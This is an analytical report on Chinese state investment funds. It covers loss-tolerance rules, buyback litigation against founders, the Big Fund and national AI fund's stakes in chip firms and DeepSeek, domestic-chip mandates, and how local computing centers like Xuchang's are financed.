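Suppose a fund puts 10 million yuan into each of ten young companies. Seven fail and return nothing, two return their 10 million, and one returns 30 million. The fund loses 50 million of its 100 million yuan, the most that a 50 percent cap on losses allows. An auditor who reviews each project separately finds seven losses of state assets, totaling 70 million yuan.

The date of the assessment also matters. Failures usually come before successes, so the cap protects the manager only if the assessor is willing to wait for the successes. If the seven companies fail in the first four years and the fund sells nothing until the ninth, its accounts will show a 70 percent loss for five years, assuming it values the three survivors at cost.

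The result also depends heavily on one company. If the manager had made the same ten decisions but the winner had returned 20 million yuan instead of 30 million, the fund would have lost 60 percent, which is over Guiyang's limit but within Hefei's.

Under Guiyang's draft, assessors are to evaluate the fund as a whole. But the manager receives only 70 percent of each year's fee at first. The other 30 percent depends on an annual evaluation that includes financial results, so a bad year can still reduce the manager's fee.

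### State assets and lifetime accountability

Chinese officials and state companies have a duty to preserve the value of public property. Many local governments write phrases like "no loss of state assets" and "lifetime accountability" into their investment terms, according to KrASIA's *How will China's government investment funds evolve under new guidelines?* Lifetime accountability means that people can be held responsible for a decision long after they have left the job.

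Guo Libo, founder of LP Institute, told KrASIA that funds with only budget money are fairly flexible, but that oversight is stricter when state-owned assets are involved. Many guidance funds have both. State owners, auditors and fund managers also apply fault-tolerance rules inconsistently.

Chongqing's fund regulations of February 2026 show how this can happen. The finance department oversees government funds, and the state-assets regulator oversees the funds of state companies. Both are supposed to follow the national wording on tolerance, and Chongqing gives no figure for tolerable losses. But state companies must also regularly audit their funds' key projects and the decisions behind them. Their auditors therefore have to look at individual projects, even though the people who assess the fund are not supposed to judge it by them.

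Hefei has the most detailed procedure for approving a loss. The fund manager first explains the loss and hires an accounting firm for a special audit. An office of the city's Party committee then decides whether to write off the loss and whether to excuse the manager. The 2025 revision gave the office the power to excuse managers.

To be excused, a manager must have followed the law and industrial policy, researched the investment, gained nothing improper from it, and taken reasonable steps to limit the loss. The old rules also specifically excused losses caused by a company's choice of technology. The new list omits this, though the office can still excuse such losses under broader headings. Backing the wrong technology is one of the most likely ways for a chip start-up to fail, so although the city raised the permitted loss, managers can be less sure of being excused for a common cause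 of it.

### Buyback clauses and lawsuits

Fund managers can also protect themselves by making someone else responsible for the loss. A buyback clause requires a company or its founder to repurchase an investor's shares at an agreed return if the company misses a target, most often a deadline for listing on a stock exchange.

Such clauses appear in about 90 percent of Chinese private-equity and venture capital deals, according to Caixin's *China's PE Investors Left Empty-Handed as Cash-Strapped Startups Flout Compensation Deals* (2024). The Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners estimates over 80 percent, according to a news report reposted by Slashdot. The clauses are fairly rare in American venture capital.

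For years investors seldom enforced them. Wang Ronghui, who founded the childcare company Neuroo Education, said in the same report that investors had verbally promised never to do so. Wang now owes them millions of dollars. Investors' behavior changed when mainland listings fell by 30 percent in 2023 and many companies missed their deadlines at the same time.

Investors usually win buyback disputes in court but rarely recover the full amount. Lifeng Partners studied hundreds of decisions and found that courts sided with investors in more than 82 percent of these disputes. Caixin reports that investors recovered everything in only 4.62 percent of cases at the enforcement stage.

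In the ten-company example, suppose every contract required a buyback after five years at 8 percent simple interest. Each failed company or its founder would owe 14 million yuan, and the seven together would owe 98 million. The fund could claim nearly as much money as it had invested in all ten companies, but most of those who owed it could not pay.

State investors take part in these suits. Shenzhen Capital Group, which the local government backs, issued a tender in 2024 to recover money invested in 2011. That was one of at least 41 tenders related to litigation that the group issued between the start of 2023 and September 2024, 35 of them about buybacks. The group had invested in 1,825 projects by then, so the tenders cover only about 2 percent of them if each concerns a single project. But a threat to sue can lead a founder to settle without a lawsuit, and when one investor demands its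 money back, others often do the same immediately because they fear being left with worthless shares.

More than 90 percent of redemption suits name the founder as well as the company, according to Chen and Gao's *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). Many founders then have their assets frozen, their travel restricted and their names added to the national credit blacklist, which in effect stops them from starting another company. Caixin's *Wave of Litigation Exits in the Primary Market* (2024) describes a case in which liability passed to a founder's widow.

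Investors pursue founders partly for legal reasons. A company that buys back its own shares has to reduce its capital, which requires the founders' cooperation. Courts have generally upheld buyback promises that founders made personally but are more cautious when the company has to pay, according to ECGI's *Redemption Rights in Chinese VC Deals*.

Chen and Gao conclude that buyback rights have made equity investment resemble debt. A fund that is allowed to lose half its money may still pursue a founder for full repayment, in which case the state's tolerance of losses protects only the fund's manager. Hefei's requirement to take reasonable steps to limit losses may even encourage lawsuits against founders, because suing is a good way for a manager to show an auditor that they tried to recover the money.

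### Court guidance and new rules in 2025 and 2026

If a contract doesn't say how long an investor has to demand a buyback, courts set a default limit of six months from the missed target, after which the right lapses. Chen and Gao note that this is in line with the Supreme Court's 2024 guidance. The limit spares founders from indefinite liability but makes waiting riskier for investors. A state fund manager who gives a struggling company another year might lose the claim, and would then have to explain that to an auditor.

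By February 2026, investors were enforcing buyback clauses far more often than in better times, according to Caixin's *Why China’s Venture Capital Buyback Safety Net Is Fraying* (2026). Industry guidance was moving toward "reasonable" use of buybacks and more flexible ways to exit.

In April 2026, Shanghai's state-assets regulator issued guidelines for the investment funds of the companies it supervises. The guidelines accompany trial rules on assessing these funds and excusing managers who acted diligently. This is promising because state-assets regulators are the bodies whose stricter oversight Guo described.

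In June 2026, the State Council's General Office followed with Document No. 54, which covers private investment funds in general. GMT8 Press' *Promote the issuance of judicial documents for handling cases of crimes* (2026) reports that the document includes plans to regulate valuation-adjustment agreements, which often contain buyback clauses. Wang Jinghua's *从扩规模到提质量* (2026), an analysis for the credit-rating agency Dagong, adds that regulators will change how they assess funds and crack down on debt disguised as equity. If they treat strict buyback clauses as disguised debt, state funds will have to find other protection.

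Much of Document No. 54 could also make managers more careful. The General Office complained that some state investors were failing to meet their responsibilities and that some private funds had become vehicles for corruption. In principle, counties and districts may no longer set up government funds. The two most permissive rules in the table came from districts, Nanshan and Guangzhou Development District. Their existing funds can presumably continue, but other districts will find it harder to copy them.

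### Have managers started to take more risk?

Supporters of the new rules can cite Nanshan. Yu Haojun, chief financial officer of the company that runs the district's fund, told Li that more institutions wanted to set up joint funds with it, and that the 100 percent limit had eased their worries. More than 100 companies had applied for money by May 2025. Yu's remark also suggests that the older promise to excuse diligent managers had not reassured people enough.

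The Nanshan evidence is weak, though. Applications show only that companies want money, and Li also credits the success of Chinese AI products for the renewed interest. The company had made 60 percent of its investments before the Series A stage, usually a start-up's first large funding round. But it had been investing since 2022, so many of those investments probably came before the new limit.

Skeptics think managers will stay cautious because officials decide whether to exempt them only after the money is lost. Some later review is unavoidable, since nobody can certify in advance that a manager will be diligent. But the reviewer already knows the company failed, and may be applying different rules from those in force when the manager invested. Hefei's rules expire at the end of 2026, while its fund can hold shares for up to ten years, so a manager who invests this year has no firm assurance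 about how officials will treat a loss in 2032.

A city may find it hard to keep a promise not to punish the person who chose a bad project, which is the soft-budget problem in reverse. Guiyang's draft partly addresses this by having an observer attend the investment committee's meetings and give an opinion on whether each deal complies with the rules, but not on its commercial value. The opinion leaves a record from before anyone knew the outcome.

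The rise in lawsuits is only weak evidence for the skeptics' view of the new rules. Most suits concern contracts signed years ago, and a manager who inherits a buyback claim can hardly ignore it. Still, the skeptics' account seems more likely for funds that include state companies' money, at least until measures like Shanghai's have had time to work.

Published write-offs would be the best evidence of whether managers are punished for losses. Hefei's procedure produces an audit report and a formal decision, but its rules do not require the city to publish them. A useful record would give the size of each loss, the reason for it, and what happened to the manager. It would need to include some large losses, because a fund that backs only safe companies will have no sanctions to report, even if it would punish a manager for a large loss.

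New contracts could show sooner whether the rules are working. If the rules are working, funds with generous loss limits should be dropping founders' personal buyback obligations from new deals and investing in younger companies than they did before 2025. If nine in ten of their new contracts still contain a buyback clause, their managers probably don't expect the promise to tolerate losses to be kept.

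## The national semiconductor fund and its move into AI

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, has bought shares in Chinese chip companies for the central government since 2014. It went through a decade of gains, losses and scandals before Document No. 1 promised tolerance for losses, so its history shows official attitudes over a longer period than any city fund's does. Since 2025 it has also supplied the money for a national AI fund, which owns a small stake in the model developer DeepSeek.

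### Three phases

The Big Fund consists of three separate companies, each with its own shareholders.

| Phase | Founded | Size (billion yuan) | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7 | Chip factories, with smaller stakes in packaging, design and equipment firms |
| Second | 2019 | About 204 | Chip factories, memory makers and their suppliers |
| Third | 2024 | 344 | Packaging, equipment, materials, computing chips and AI companies |

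The finance ministry was the largest shareholder in the first phase, and the China Development Bank, China Tobacco and China Mobile also invested. About two-thirds of the phase's investment went to manufacturing and only about 6 percent to equipment and materials. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) counts 23 companies that received money in this phase. They included the memory maker YMTC and two foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong, which make chips to other companies' designs.

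By 2019, the United States had begun to restrict sales to Chinese technology companies, and the fund's second phase put more money into the supply chain, though factories remained its priority. Its largest single investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. It also owns about 8.7 percent of CXMT, a memory maker in Hefei, and the first two phases together own about 23 percent of YMTC.

The third phase, at 344 billion yuan, is larger than the first two combined. *Beijing answers Biden’s CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) lists the finance ministry as the largest shareholder, alongside state banks and investment firms owned by the Beijing and Shenzhen governments. The six largest state banks promised 114 billion yuan, a third of the total, and have up to ten years to pay it.

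The banks also took on a new kind of risk by investing in the Big Fund, which made them indirect shareholders in chip makers. If a chip maker fails, a bank that lent to it has a claim ahead of the shareholders, who are paid last.

All three phases have long lives. The plan for the first was to invest for five years and recover the money over the next five, with another five in reserve. The third runs for 15 years, until 2039.

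### What the fund has earned

The Big Fund began selling at the end of 2019, when it announced small share sales in three listed chip designers, Goodix, GigaDevice and Goke. It had paid about 94 yuan a share for its Goodix stake in 2017, and the price had roughly doubled by the announcement. The first phase was then five years old, so the sales followed its original schedule.

The fund doesn't publish a full list of its purchases and sales, so outsiders can't calculate its overall return. The deals they can see probably make the return look better than it is, because a listed company has to announce when a large shareholder sells, while an unlisted company can lose most of its value without any public notice.

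Some of the fund's largest holdings have become easier to sell but have not yet produced any cash. The fund used to own part of SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, until SMIC bought out the subsidiary's minority owners with new SMIC shares. The deal made the fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). Its shares now have a daily market price, but it could hardly sell them quickly, because a large sale would push the price down and investors might take it as a sign that the government had lost confidence in the country's most important foundry.

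CXMT and YMTC have also turned to the stock market in 2026. If their shares hold their value, the Big Fund may well end its first two phases with a profit, but that profit may not be enough to justify the risk and the wait. Doubling an investment in twelve years returns about 6 percent a year, less than most private funds would accept for backing a new chip maker.

### Investigations and failures

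In July 2022, anti-corruption investigators opened cases against Ding Wenwu, the fund's general manager, and Lu Jun, who had run the company that managed its investments. Cases against several of their colleagues followed. According to Gao, China's leaders were frustrated at the time by years of failure to develop chips that could replace American ones.

The official accusations concerned corruption, so the investigations were not necessarily punishment for that failure. No fault-tolerance rule excuses corruption, and a manager can take bribes while making good investments. The cases probably still made other fund managers more cautious, since a failed deal gives an investigator an obvious place to start.

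Two large chip ventures collapsed in the same period, and people often mention them together with the fund.

Tsinghua Unigroup was a chip conglomerate majority-owned by Tsinghua University through a holding company. It borrowed heavily to buy other companies and defaulted on a 1.3 billion yuan bond in November 2020. A court-supervised restructuring wiped out its shareholders, and a state-backed consortium took it over in 2022. In 2025, a court gave its former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption.

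The Big Fund had financed two of Unigroup's main businesses, YMTC and the phone-chip designer Unisoc, and both survived the bankruptcy. The parent company's lenders and owners bore most of the immediate trouble, while the fund kept its shares in the businesses whose factories and engineers the government cared about.

Wuhan Hongxin planned to spend 128 billion yuan on an advanced chip factory. A district government in Wuhan supported the company from 2017, but its private founders had little experience with chips and never supplied the capital they had promised. The district took over the company in 2020 and closed it the next year, before it produced any chips. The Big Fund was never a shareholder. A national fund with professional managers was supposed to prevent local failures of this kind.

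After all this, the government made the third phase about 70 percent larger than the second. The central state has been very tolerant of disappointment in the program as a whole, but much less tolerant of the people in charge. It let Unigroup's owners lose everything, and it divided most of the third phase's money among three managers instead of leaving it all with the firm at the center of the 2022 cases.

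American export controls could also explain the fund's growth. They made domestic chips much more valuable to China between 2019 and 2024, so even a government with little patience for losses might have raised its spending. The growth is therefore better evidence of how much Beijing wants domestic chips than of how it would treat losses in an industry it cared about less.

### From factories to computing chips

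TrendForce describes three lines of investment in the fund's third phase: packaging and reusable chip designs, equipment and materials, and AI computing chips. The third phase has mostly avoided investing in ordinary chip factories.

Packaging is the last step of chipmaking, in which a factory encloses a finished chip and connects it to a circuit board. It used to be cheap, but for AI it has become one of the hardest steps. An AI processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside it, and manufacturers can build a large processor by joining several smaller pieces, called chiplets. For a country that can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, good packaging makes up for part of what its factories can't do on a single piece of silicon.

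The packaging fund has about 93 billion yuan, but by August 2026 it had disclosed only two investments. It paid 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent of a company that owns designs for image and display processing, and bought 18 percent of a chiplet packaging firm in Hefei. The equipment and materials fund, with about 71 billion yuan, has been the most active. In one of its best-known deals, it invested 450 million yuan in a subsidiary of the toolmaker Piotech that builds machines for bonding stacked chips.

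These sums are tiny compared with the funds' capital, since 300 million yuan is about 0.3 percent of 93 billion. Other deals have surely gone unreported, and equipment makers need far less money than foundries do. But the third phase was more than two years old by then, and its size is so far a poor guide to how much money chip companies have received.

The fund has invested in several different designs of computing chips. YunSilicon makes chips that move data between processors, TsingMicro makes chips that do calculations inside the memory, and Beijing Aijie Kexin designs general-purpose AI accelerators. If one approach fails, the others may still succeed, so this kind of portfolio suits a rule that assesses a fund as a whole.

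Other state investors buy into chips without going through the Big Fund. In July 2026 the state insurer China Life planned to put 4.999 billion yuan into a new 5 billion yuan semiconductor fund, according to *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy* (Li, 2026). Insurers suit long investments because they often don't have to pay claims for decades. But they do have to pay eventually, so they can't accept losses for the sake of industrial policy as easily as the finance ministry can.

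### The national AI fund

In January 2025 the industry and finance ministries set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), an independent tally, lists the third phase of the Big Fund as the AI fund's only limited partner, contributing 60 billion of the 60.06 billion yuan. Adding the AI fund to the Big Fund's 344 billion yuan would therefore count the same money twice.

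The AI fund runs for 13 years and ends shortly before the third phase does. Guozhi Investment, a state-backed company, manages it. The fund can invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and an official overseeing it singled out robots as a priority, according to Cao in *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*.

The fund has spent slowly. Sina found about 16 investments by October 2026 and could trace about 5.4 billion yuan of investment, less than a tenth of the fund's total. At a press conference that month, an industry ministry official said the fund had backed a number of high-quality projects but didn't name them. China Mobile's fund, which is less than half the size and three years older, had invested in 58 companies.

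Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) lists three direct investments that were public at that point, all in leading model developers. The fund put about 980 million yuan into DeepSeek and 1.4 billion into Kling AI, the video-generation business of Kuaishou. It also joined a funding round that valued Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, at $35 billion.

Officials had described the fund as a source of money for early-stage projects, but Kling AI was worth more than 120 billion yuan at the price the fund paid, and DeepSeek was worth 350 billion. These companies could easily have raised the money elsewhere, and stakes of about 1 percent or less bring little influence. The fund may have wanted information and a relationship with the companies more than a large return. It may also have thought that not investing in the country's most famous AI developers would look worse than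 overpaying for the stakes.

The fund's smaller deals fit its original purpose better. It became a shareholder of the accelerator designer Aijie Kexin in July 2026, according to National Business Daily's *国家人工智能产业基金入股艾捷科芯* (2026). Sina also lists robot makers such as Galbot and Deep Robotics.

By October 2026, no company had gone public with the AI fund already among its shareholders, which is unsurprising because the fund was only 21 months old. The China Internet Investment Fund, another national fund, led a funding round for the speech-technology company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list. At that pace, a company the AI fund backed in 2026 would list in 2033, leaving the fund about five years to sell its shares.

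### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek had refused outside investors since its founding in 2023 and relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had started earlier. In mid-April 2026 it began talks about raising about $300 million at a valuation of $10 billion. By April 22, Tencent and Alibaba were negotiating to invest at a valuation of more than $20 billion.

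In early May, the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead DeepSeek's funding round at a valuation of about $45 billion. Some outlets presented the fund's lead as fact, including TNW in the headline *China's Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*, though the article itself said that no deal had closed. A month later, TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (June 4, 2026) reported that the talks centered on Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and that the fundraising target was around 50 billion yuan.

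The Information reported in mid-June that the round had closed with more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), at a valuation above $50 billion. Liang was the largest investor. The other investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang managed, not directly into DeepSeek. They gave up their voting rights and agreed to hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner.

According to The Paypers, only the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and was free to sell at any time.

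Company records from July show that the AI fund had about 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and the partnership had 8.52 percent, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Tencent owned about a third of the partnership. CATL and an investment firm linked to it owned about 17 percent, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital had about 10 percent each. Neither the Big Fund nor Alibaba appeared in the records.

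The records also support the amounts reported in the press. At a valuation of 350 billion yuan, the partnership's share was worth about 29.8 billion. Adding roughly 1 billion from the AI fund and the 20 billion that Liang reportedly committed brings the total to just over 50 billion.

The May reports were right that the Big Fund was interested in DeepSeek, but their forecast was wrong. Big Fund money reached DeepSeek through the AI fund and made up only 2 percent of the round.

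A second funding round began within weeks but nearly stalled in July, after posts spread online about a transcript of a meeting at which Liang had reportedly spoken of DeepSeek's reliance on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg could not confirm that the transcript was real, according to Fortune (2026). The company went ahead, and by the end of October it had raised 105.5 billion yuan, twice its first target.

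The main reported contributions are listed below in billions of yuan. Most of the June figures come from TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), and most of the October figures come from Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

| Investor | June round | October round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | Not reported |
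| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL (with its chairman in October) | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| National AI fund | 1 | 1 |
| China Mobile | None | About 8 |
| CITIC Securities | None | About 8 |
| Whole round | More than 50 | 105.5 |

State investors supplied about 27 percent of the October round, or some 28 billion yuan. Most of it came from operating companies such as China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the state-owned securities firms. China Mobile alone invested more in DeepSeek than the total Sina could trace to the national AI fund across all the fund's deals. The figures for China Mobile and CITIC are calculated from their shares of the second investment partnership, which Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) took from company records.

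SMIC and CXMT, two of the Big Fund's largest holdings, also invested in DeepSeek. A chip company has good reasons to own part of an AI developer that might buy its products. But if DeepSeek got into trouble, the Big Fund could lose money in two ways, because DeepSeek would order fewer chips and its shares would lose value.

The October round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan. The AI fund's first investment had gained about 46 percent on paper in four months, after allowing for the new shares. State investors together owned about 5 percent of the company, though most of them have no votes if the second partnership works like the first.

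Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, argues that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on the expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. This is close to Kornai's definition of a soft budget constraint, except that investors have formed the expectation before any rescue. The state has not publicly committed to a rescue, and private companies and funds, which have more money at stake, may simply believe in the technology. Still, if the expectation helps a company raise money, the company has less need to show revenue.

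Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) describes computing power as the main priority of the October round and mentions a large data center that DeepSeek is building in Ulanqab. According to Eastmoney, the company doubled its target partly because the price of Nvidia's best chips was rising. State investors may therefore be helping DeepSeek buy foreign chips, although other parts of the state have been telling data centers not to use them.

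### Rules that create customers

Chinese customers generally prefer Nvidia when they can get it, so the government has used its influence over data centers to create a market for the chips it finances.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centers with any state funding could use only domestic AI chips. Officials told projects less than 30 percent complete to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and would decide case by case on projects further along. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the government did not publish the rule. The national computing network planned in 2026 would reportedly have a slightly looser requirement, with 80 percent of its chips coming from domestic suppliers.

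The rule's phrase "any state funding" clearly covers a city's computing center, but it is less clear whether it covers a private data center whose owner has a state fund among its shareholders. DeepSeek's campus in Ulanqab would be an important test, because about a quarter of the company's last funding round came from state investors.

Rules like these also make the Big Fund's results harder to judge, because they can raise its returns at the expense of other parts of the state. Suppose a city's computing center pays 130 million yuan for domestic servers when foreign servers that do the same work would cost 100 million. If 20 million of the difference becomes extra profit for the chip maker, and the Big Fund owns a tenth of the company, the fund's share of the extra profit is 2 million yuan, while the city is 30 million worse off.

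### What the buyer gives up

In April 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared Huawei's largest AI system with Nvidia's. Huawei's had a rated speed of about 300 PFLOPS, against about 180 for Nvidia's. Huawei made up for weaker chips by linking 384 of them, while Nvidia's system had 72. Huawei's system also drew about 559 kilowatts against 145, or 2.3 times as much power for each unit of rated speed. Both companies have since brought out newer products, so the exact ratio is out of date.

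Cheap power in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou makes the inefficiency of domestic chips easier to tolerate than it would be in most countries. Local governments have also absorbed part of the extra power cost from their own budgets. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces were cutting power bills by up to half for data centers that used domestic chips.

Software is a harder problem. Most AI developers have written their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and have to rewrite and retest parts of it for a Huawei chip. They have to repeat some of that work if they switch to another Chinese brand. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025 and went back to Nvidia after repeated technical failures. DeepSeek kept Huawei's chips for inference, where a fault does less damage because it doesn't interrupt a training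 run that lasts for weeks.

A local center that buys domestic chips therefore loses some potential customers as well as some performance. It can still serve users who run finished models, but it will struggle to attract companies that want to train new ones.

### Paying for security of supply

The case for accepting these costs starts with American export controls. The United States has already cut China off from Nvidia's best chips and the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Chinese planners have to assume that it could also block whatever it still allows.

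This argument is weak for a single data center. Nvidia chips already installed keep working after an export ban. The center might have trouble with repairs or expansion, but it would probably still get more computing from them than from domestic chips at the same price.

The argument is much stronger for the country as a whole. Chip makers improve by producing in volume, and their software improves when thousands of users find the faults. If every buyer waits until domestic chips are as good as Nvidia's, those chips may never catch up. Each buyer bears all the drawbacks of using a worse chip today but shares the benefit of a stronger domestic industry with everyone, which is a standard reason for a government to intervene.

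Whether the cost is reasonable depends on how likely a cutoff is and how much of the damage the rule would prevent. Suppose the rule makes state-funded centers spend an extra 10 billion yuan a year, and a complete cutoff would cost the economy 100 billion yuan. If the domestic industry that these orders support could prevent half of that damage, the rule would pay for itself when the chance of a cutoff is above 20 percent a year. A chance that high is not outlandish after the events of 2022 to 2025. If the orders helped domestic chipmakers so little that only a tenth of the damage was prevented, the rule would break even only if a cutoff were certain every year.

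Much therefore depends on whether customers use the chips. A busy center gives Huawei revenue and steady complaints about its software, and in the long run the complaints may help it more than the revenue. A center that buys domestic chips to satisfy a rule and then finds no customers gives Huawei only the revenue. Its order still helps the factory, but it takes scarce chips that a more demanding user could have put to work.

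## How a local AI computing center is financed and why so many were built

Most cities finance a computing center with a mix of bonds, a bank loan and some cash from a company they own, rather than out of one year's budget. They count on tenants' payments to repay the debt over ten or fifteen years. The Xuchang Finance Bureau (2025) has published an unusually full account of one such project, an "edge cloud computing center" (one intended to be close to its users) in Xuchang, a city in inland Henan province.

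The plan is for 600 racks and about 7,500 servers in a four-story building made of container modules. The center is only partly for AI. Its equipment list includes just 20 servers with AI chips, 160 chips in all, which cost 11.5 million yuan of the 610 million yuan budget. The chips are Nvidia V100s and T4s, both released before 2019. A true AI center would spend most of its budget on newer chips, but a city can finance it the same way.

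### Who puts up the money

The city's bureau for government services and big data sponsors the project. The project's owner is a digital-economy company founded in 2021, which belongs to another city company and ultimately to the finance bureau. According to the bureau, the owner qualifies for bond money because it isn't one of the financing vehicles that still have hidden debts to clear. It otherwise serves the same function as those vehicles.

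The local planning office approved the feasibility study in 2023, and construction was due to run from July 2024 to June 2025.

| Source of money | Million yuan | Terms | Who has to repay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-purpose bonds | 384.64 | Mostly 15 years at 2.2 to 2.5 percent | The city, through the province |
| Postal Savings Bank loan | 120 | 10 years at about 4 percent | The company |
| The company's own money | 105.36 | None | Nobody |

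Chinese rules usually require the owner of a project like this to supply at least 20 percent of the cost as equity. The company's own money covers only 17.3 percent. The financing plan reaches 20.55 percent by counting 20 million yuan of bond money as equity, although the bureau wrote a few lines later that no bond money would be used that way.

Another 26.64 million yuan came from bonds that Henan had sold in 2018 and 2020 and later reassigned to the center. The larger of these two amounts fell due in September 2025, three months after the center's planned completion, so the center had hardly any time to earn the money to repay it.

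Once tenants start paying, the company hands the center's income to the finance bureau, which pays the bondholders through the province. The bank collects from whatever income is left. If the income doesn't cover the bonds, the finance department can cut the sponsoring bureau's budget to make up the difference. If the income doesn't cover the bank loan, the bank can only turn to the company, which has promised to use its other income or sell assets. The company may not pledge anything it bought with bond money as collateral.

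Equipment leasing is another common way to pay for servers, though Xuchang's plan doesn't use it. A leasing company buys the machines, and the center pays for them monthly. At 4 percent interest over five years, a server worth 2.4 million yuan would cost about 44,000 yuan a month. Leasing greatly reduces the money a center needs at the start, but the full payments begin at once, whereas most of Xuchang's bonds require only interest for the first five years.

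### The tenants Xuchang hopes for

The bureau listed 15 possible customers, including the speech-technology company iFlytek, the camera maker Hikvision and a large hospital in Guangzhou. Two of the 15, a China Mobile subsidiary in Hangzhou and an IT company in Fujian, had signed letters of intent. None is based in Henan, even though the center's selling point is being close to its users. Hikvision's listed needs include training large models, for which 160 old chips would be of little use.

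The owner could also fall back on renting the whole machine room to a telecom carrier to recover its money quickly. A carrier would pay less than the final users would, but it would take over finding them.

The revenue forecast is 2.98 billion yuan over 14 years. More than three-quarters of it comes from 100 of the 600 racks, where the company plans to rent out servers by the year. The company set the price at 1.9 million yuan per rack, about 30 percent below the average of eight prices from Alibaba's cloud service. It assumed that customers would fill 70 percent of the capacity in the first year, 80 percent in the second and 90 percent from then on.

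The forecast total is based on a constant price per rack, which means the company expects to charge the same for rented servers in the late 2030s as in 2024. It is very unlikely to be able to do so, because computing gets cheaper every year and customers move from old servers to new ones.

The forecast for the other 500 racks implies a rent of about 8,700 yuan a month each, assuming the same occupancy. That is perhaps a tenth to a fifth less per kilowatt than an internet company pays at a commercial data center in Fangshan, on the edge of Beijing. The Fangshan center's owner found this customer at the start of construction in 2021, according to a company disclosure in China Securities Journal (2026). The customer leased the whole site in advance for ten years, with a fixed price for the first eight, and the owner added racks in batches as the customer needed them. Owners of large centers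 often spend a year or two finding such a customer. Xuchang instead sold its bonds before finding tenants.

The bureau justified the center partly by pointing out that Xuchang's existing cloud facilities were scattered and underused. Combining small facilities can save money, but low use could also mean that the city has little demand for computing.

### How many centers were built

Most accounts of the boom include two figures from a March 2025 MIT Technology Review article by Caiwei Chen: more than 500 new data center projects announced, and at least 150 finished by the end of 2024. Chen took the first from KZ Consulting, a Chinese market-research firm, and the second from the data center committee of a state-affiliated telecom industry association. Xuchang's planners also relied on a KZ Consulting forecast that the Chinese data center market would double between 2021 and 2024.

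Chen's article gives the figure of 500 for all of 2023 and 2024, but Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* gives the same figure for only late 2023 to early 2024. The longer period seems more likely to be right, since Chen named the original source.

An announced center can also take years to open. The owner of an AI computing center in Ulanqab announced it in early 2023, started building in the third quarter of 2024 and expects to finish in late 2027, according to World Construction Network. A project like this would count toward the 500 but not the 150. So the gap between the two figures doesn't mean that the other 350 projects failed, though some probably never got past the announcement.

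Counts limited to AI computing centers suggest the same surge. In 2021, nearly 20 were operating and more than 20 were under construction, according to an index of Chinese compute translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. CAICT counted 60 finished centers by the end of 2023. Six months later, the China Telecom Research Institute counted more than 250 built or under construction, according to *智能算力年增速达65% 中国智算中心建设提速* (Liu, 2024). If the industry association used a definition similar to CAICT's, builders finished at least 90 centers in 2024, more than in all previous years combined.

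### Why officials approved them

Officials had targets to meet. In 2023 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, which set national targets for each year to 2025. The country was supposed to have 105 EFLOPS of AI compute by 2025, according to Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025). In December 2023 Shenzhen followed with a plan for 500,000 standard racks by 2025 (the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City sets target to take lead in computing power* (2023)), or about 6 percent of the number in use nationwide at the time.

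In a 2022 plan, Henan told four of its cities, including Xuchang, to build AI computing centers. Xuchang's draft plan set a target of 5,000 racks by 2025, of which the edge center would supply 600. By 2030, the city government wants more than 2,000 PFLOPS of compute and an AI industry worth over 50 billion yuan. The edge center's AI chips have a combined rated speed of about 15 PFLOPS, less than 1 percent of the compute target, so the city would have to approve much more capacity to reach it.

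Targets like these measure capacity, so an official can report a finished center in full on the day it opens, even if it has no tenants. Officials in Zhongwei, a data center hub in the northwestern region of Ningxia, told Global Times about 16 large data centers, more than a dozen projects started in 2024 and an estimated 14 billion yuan of investment. They also mentioned more than 4,000 customers, which is better evidence of success but doesn't show how much of the capacity those customers use.

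Local governments have kept setting targets for AI compute since the boom ended. The Chongqing Big Data Bureau's 2025 draft plan, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案（2025—2027年）*, set a target of 110,000 PFLOPS of AI compute available for dispatch by 2027, up from 50,000 in 2026. In the final plan, released in June 2026, the Chongqing government cut the 2027 target to 100,000 PFLOPS and halved its target for the number of AI applications. The reduced compute target for 2027 is still twice the draft's target for 2026.

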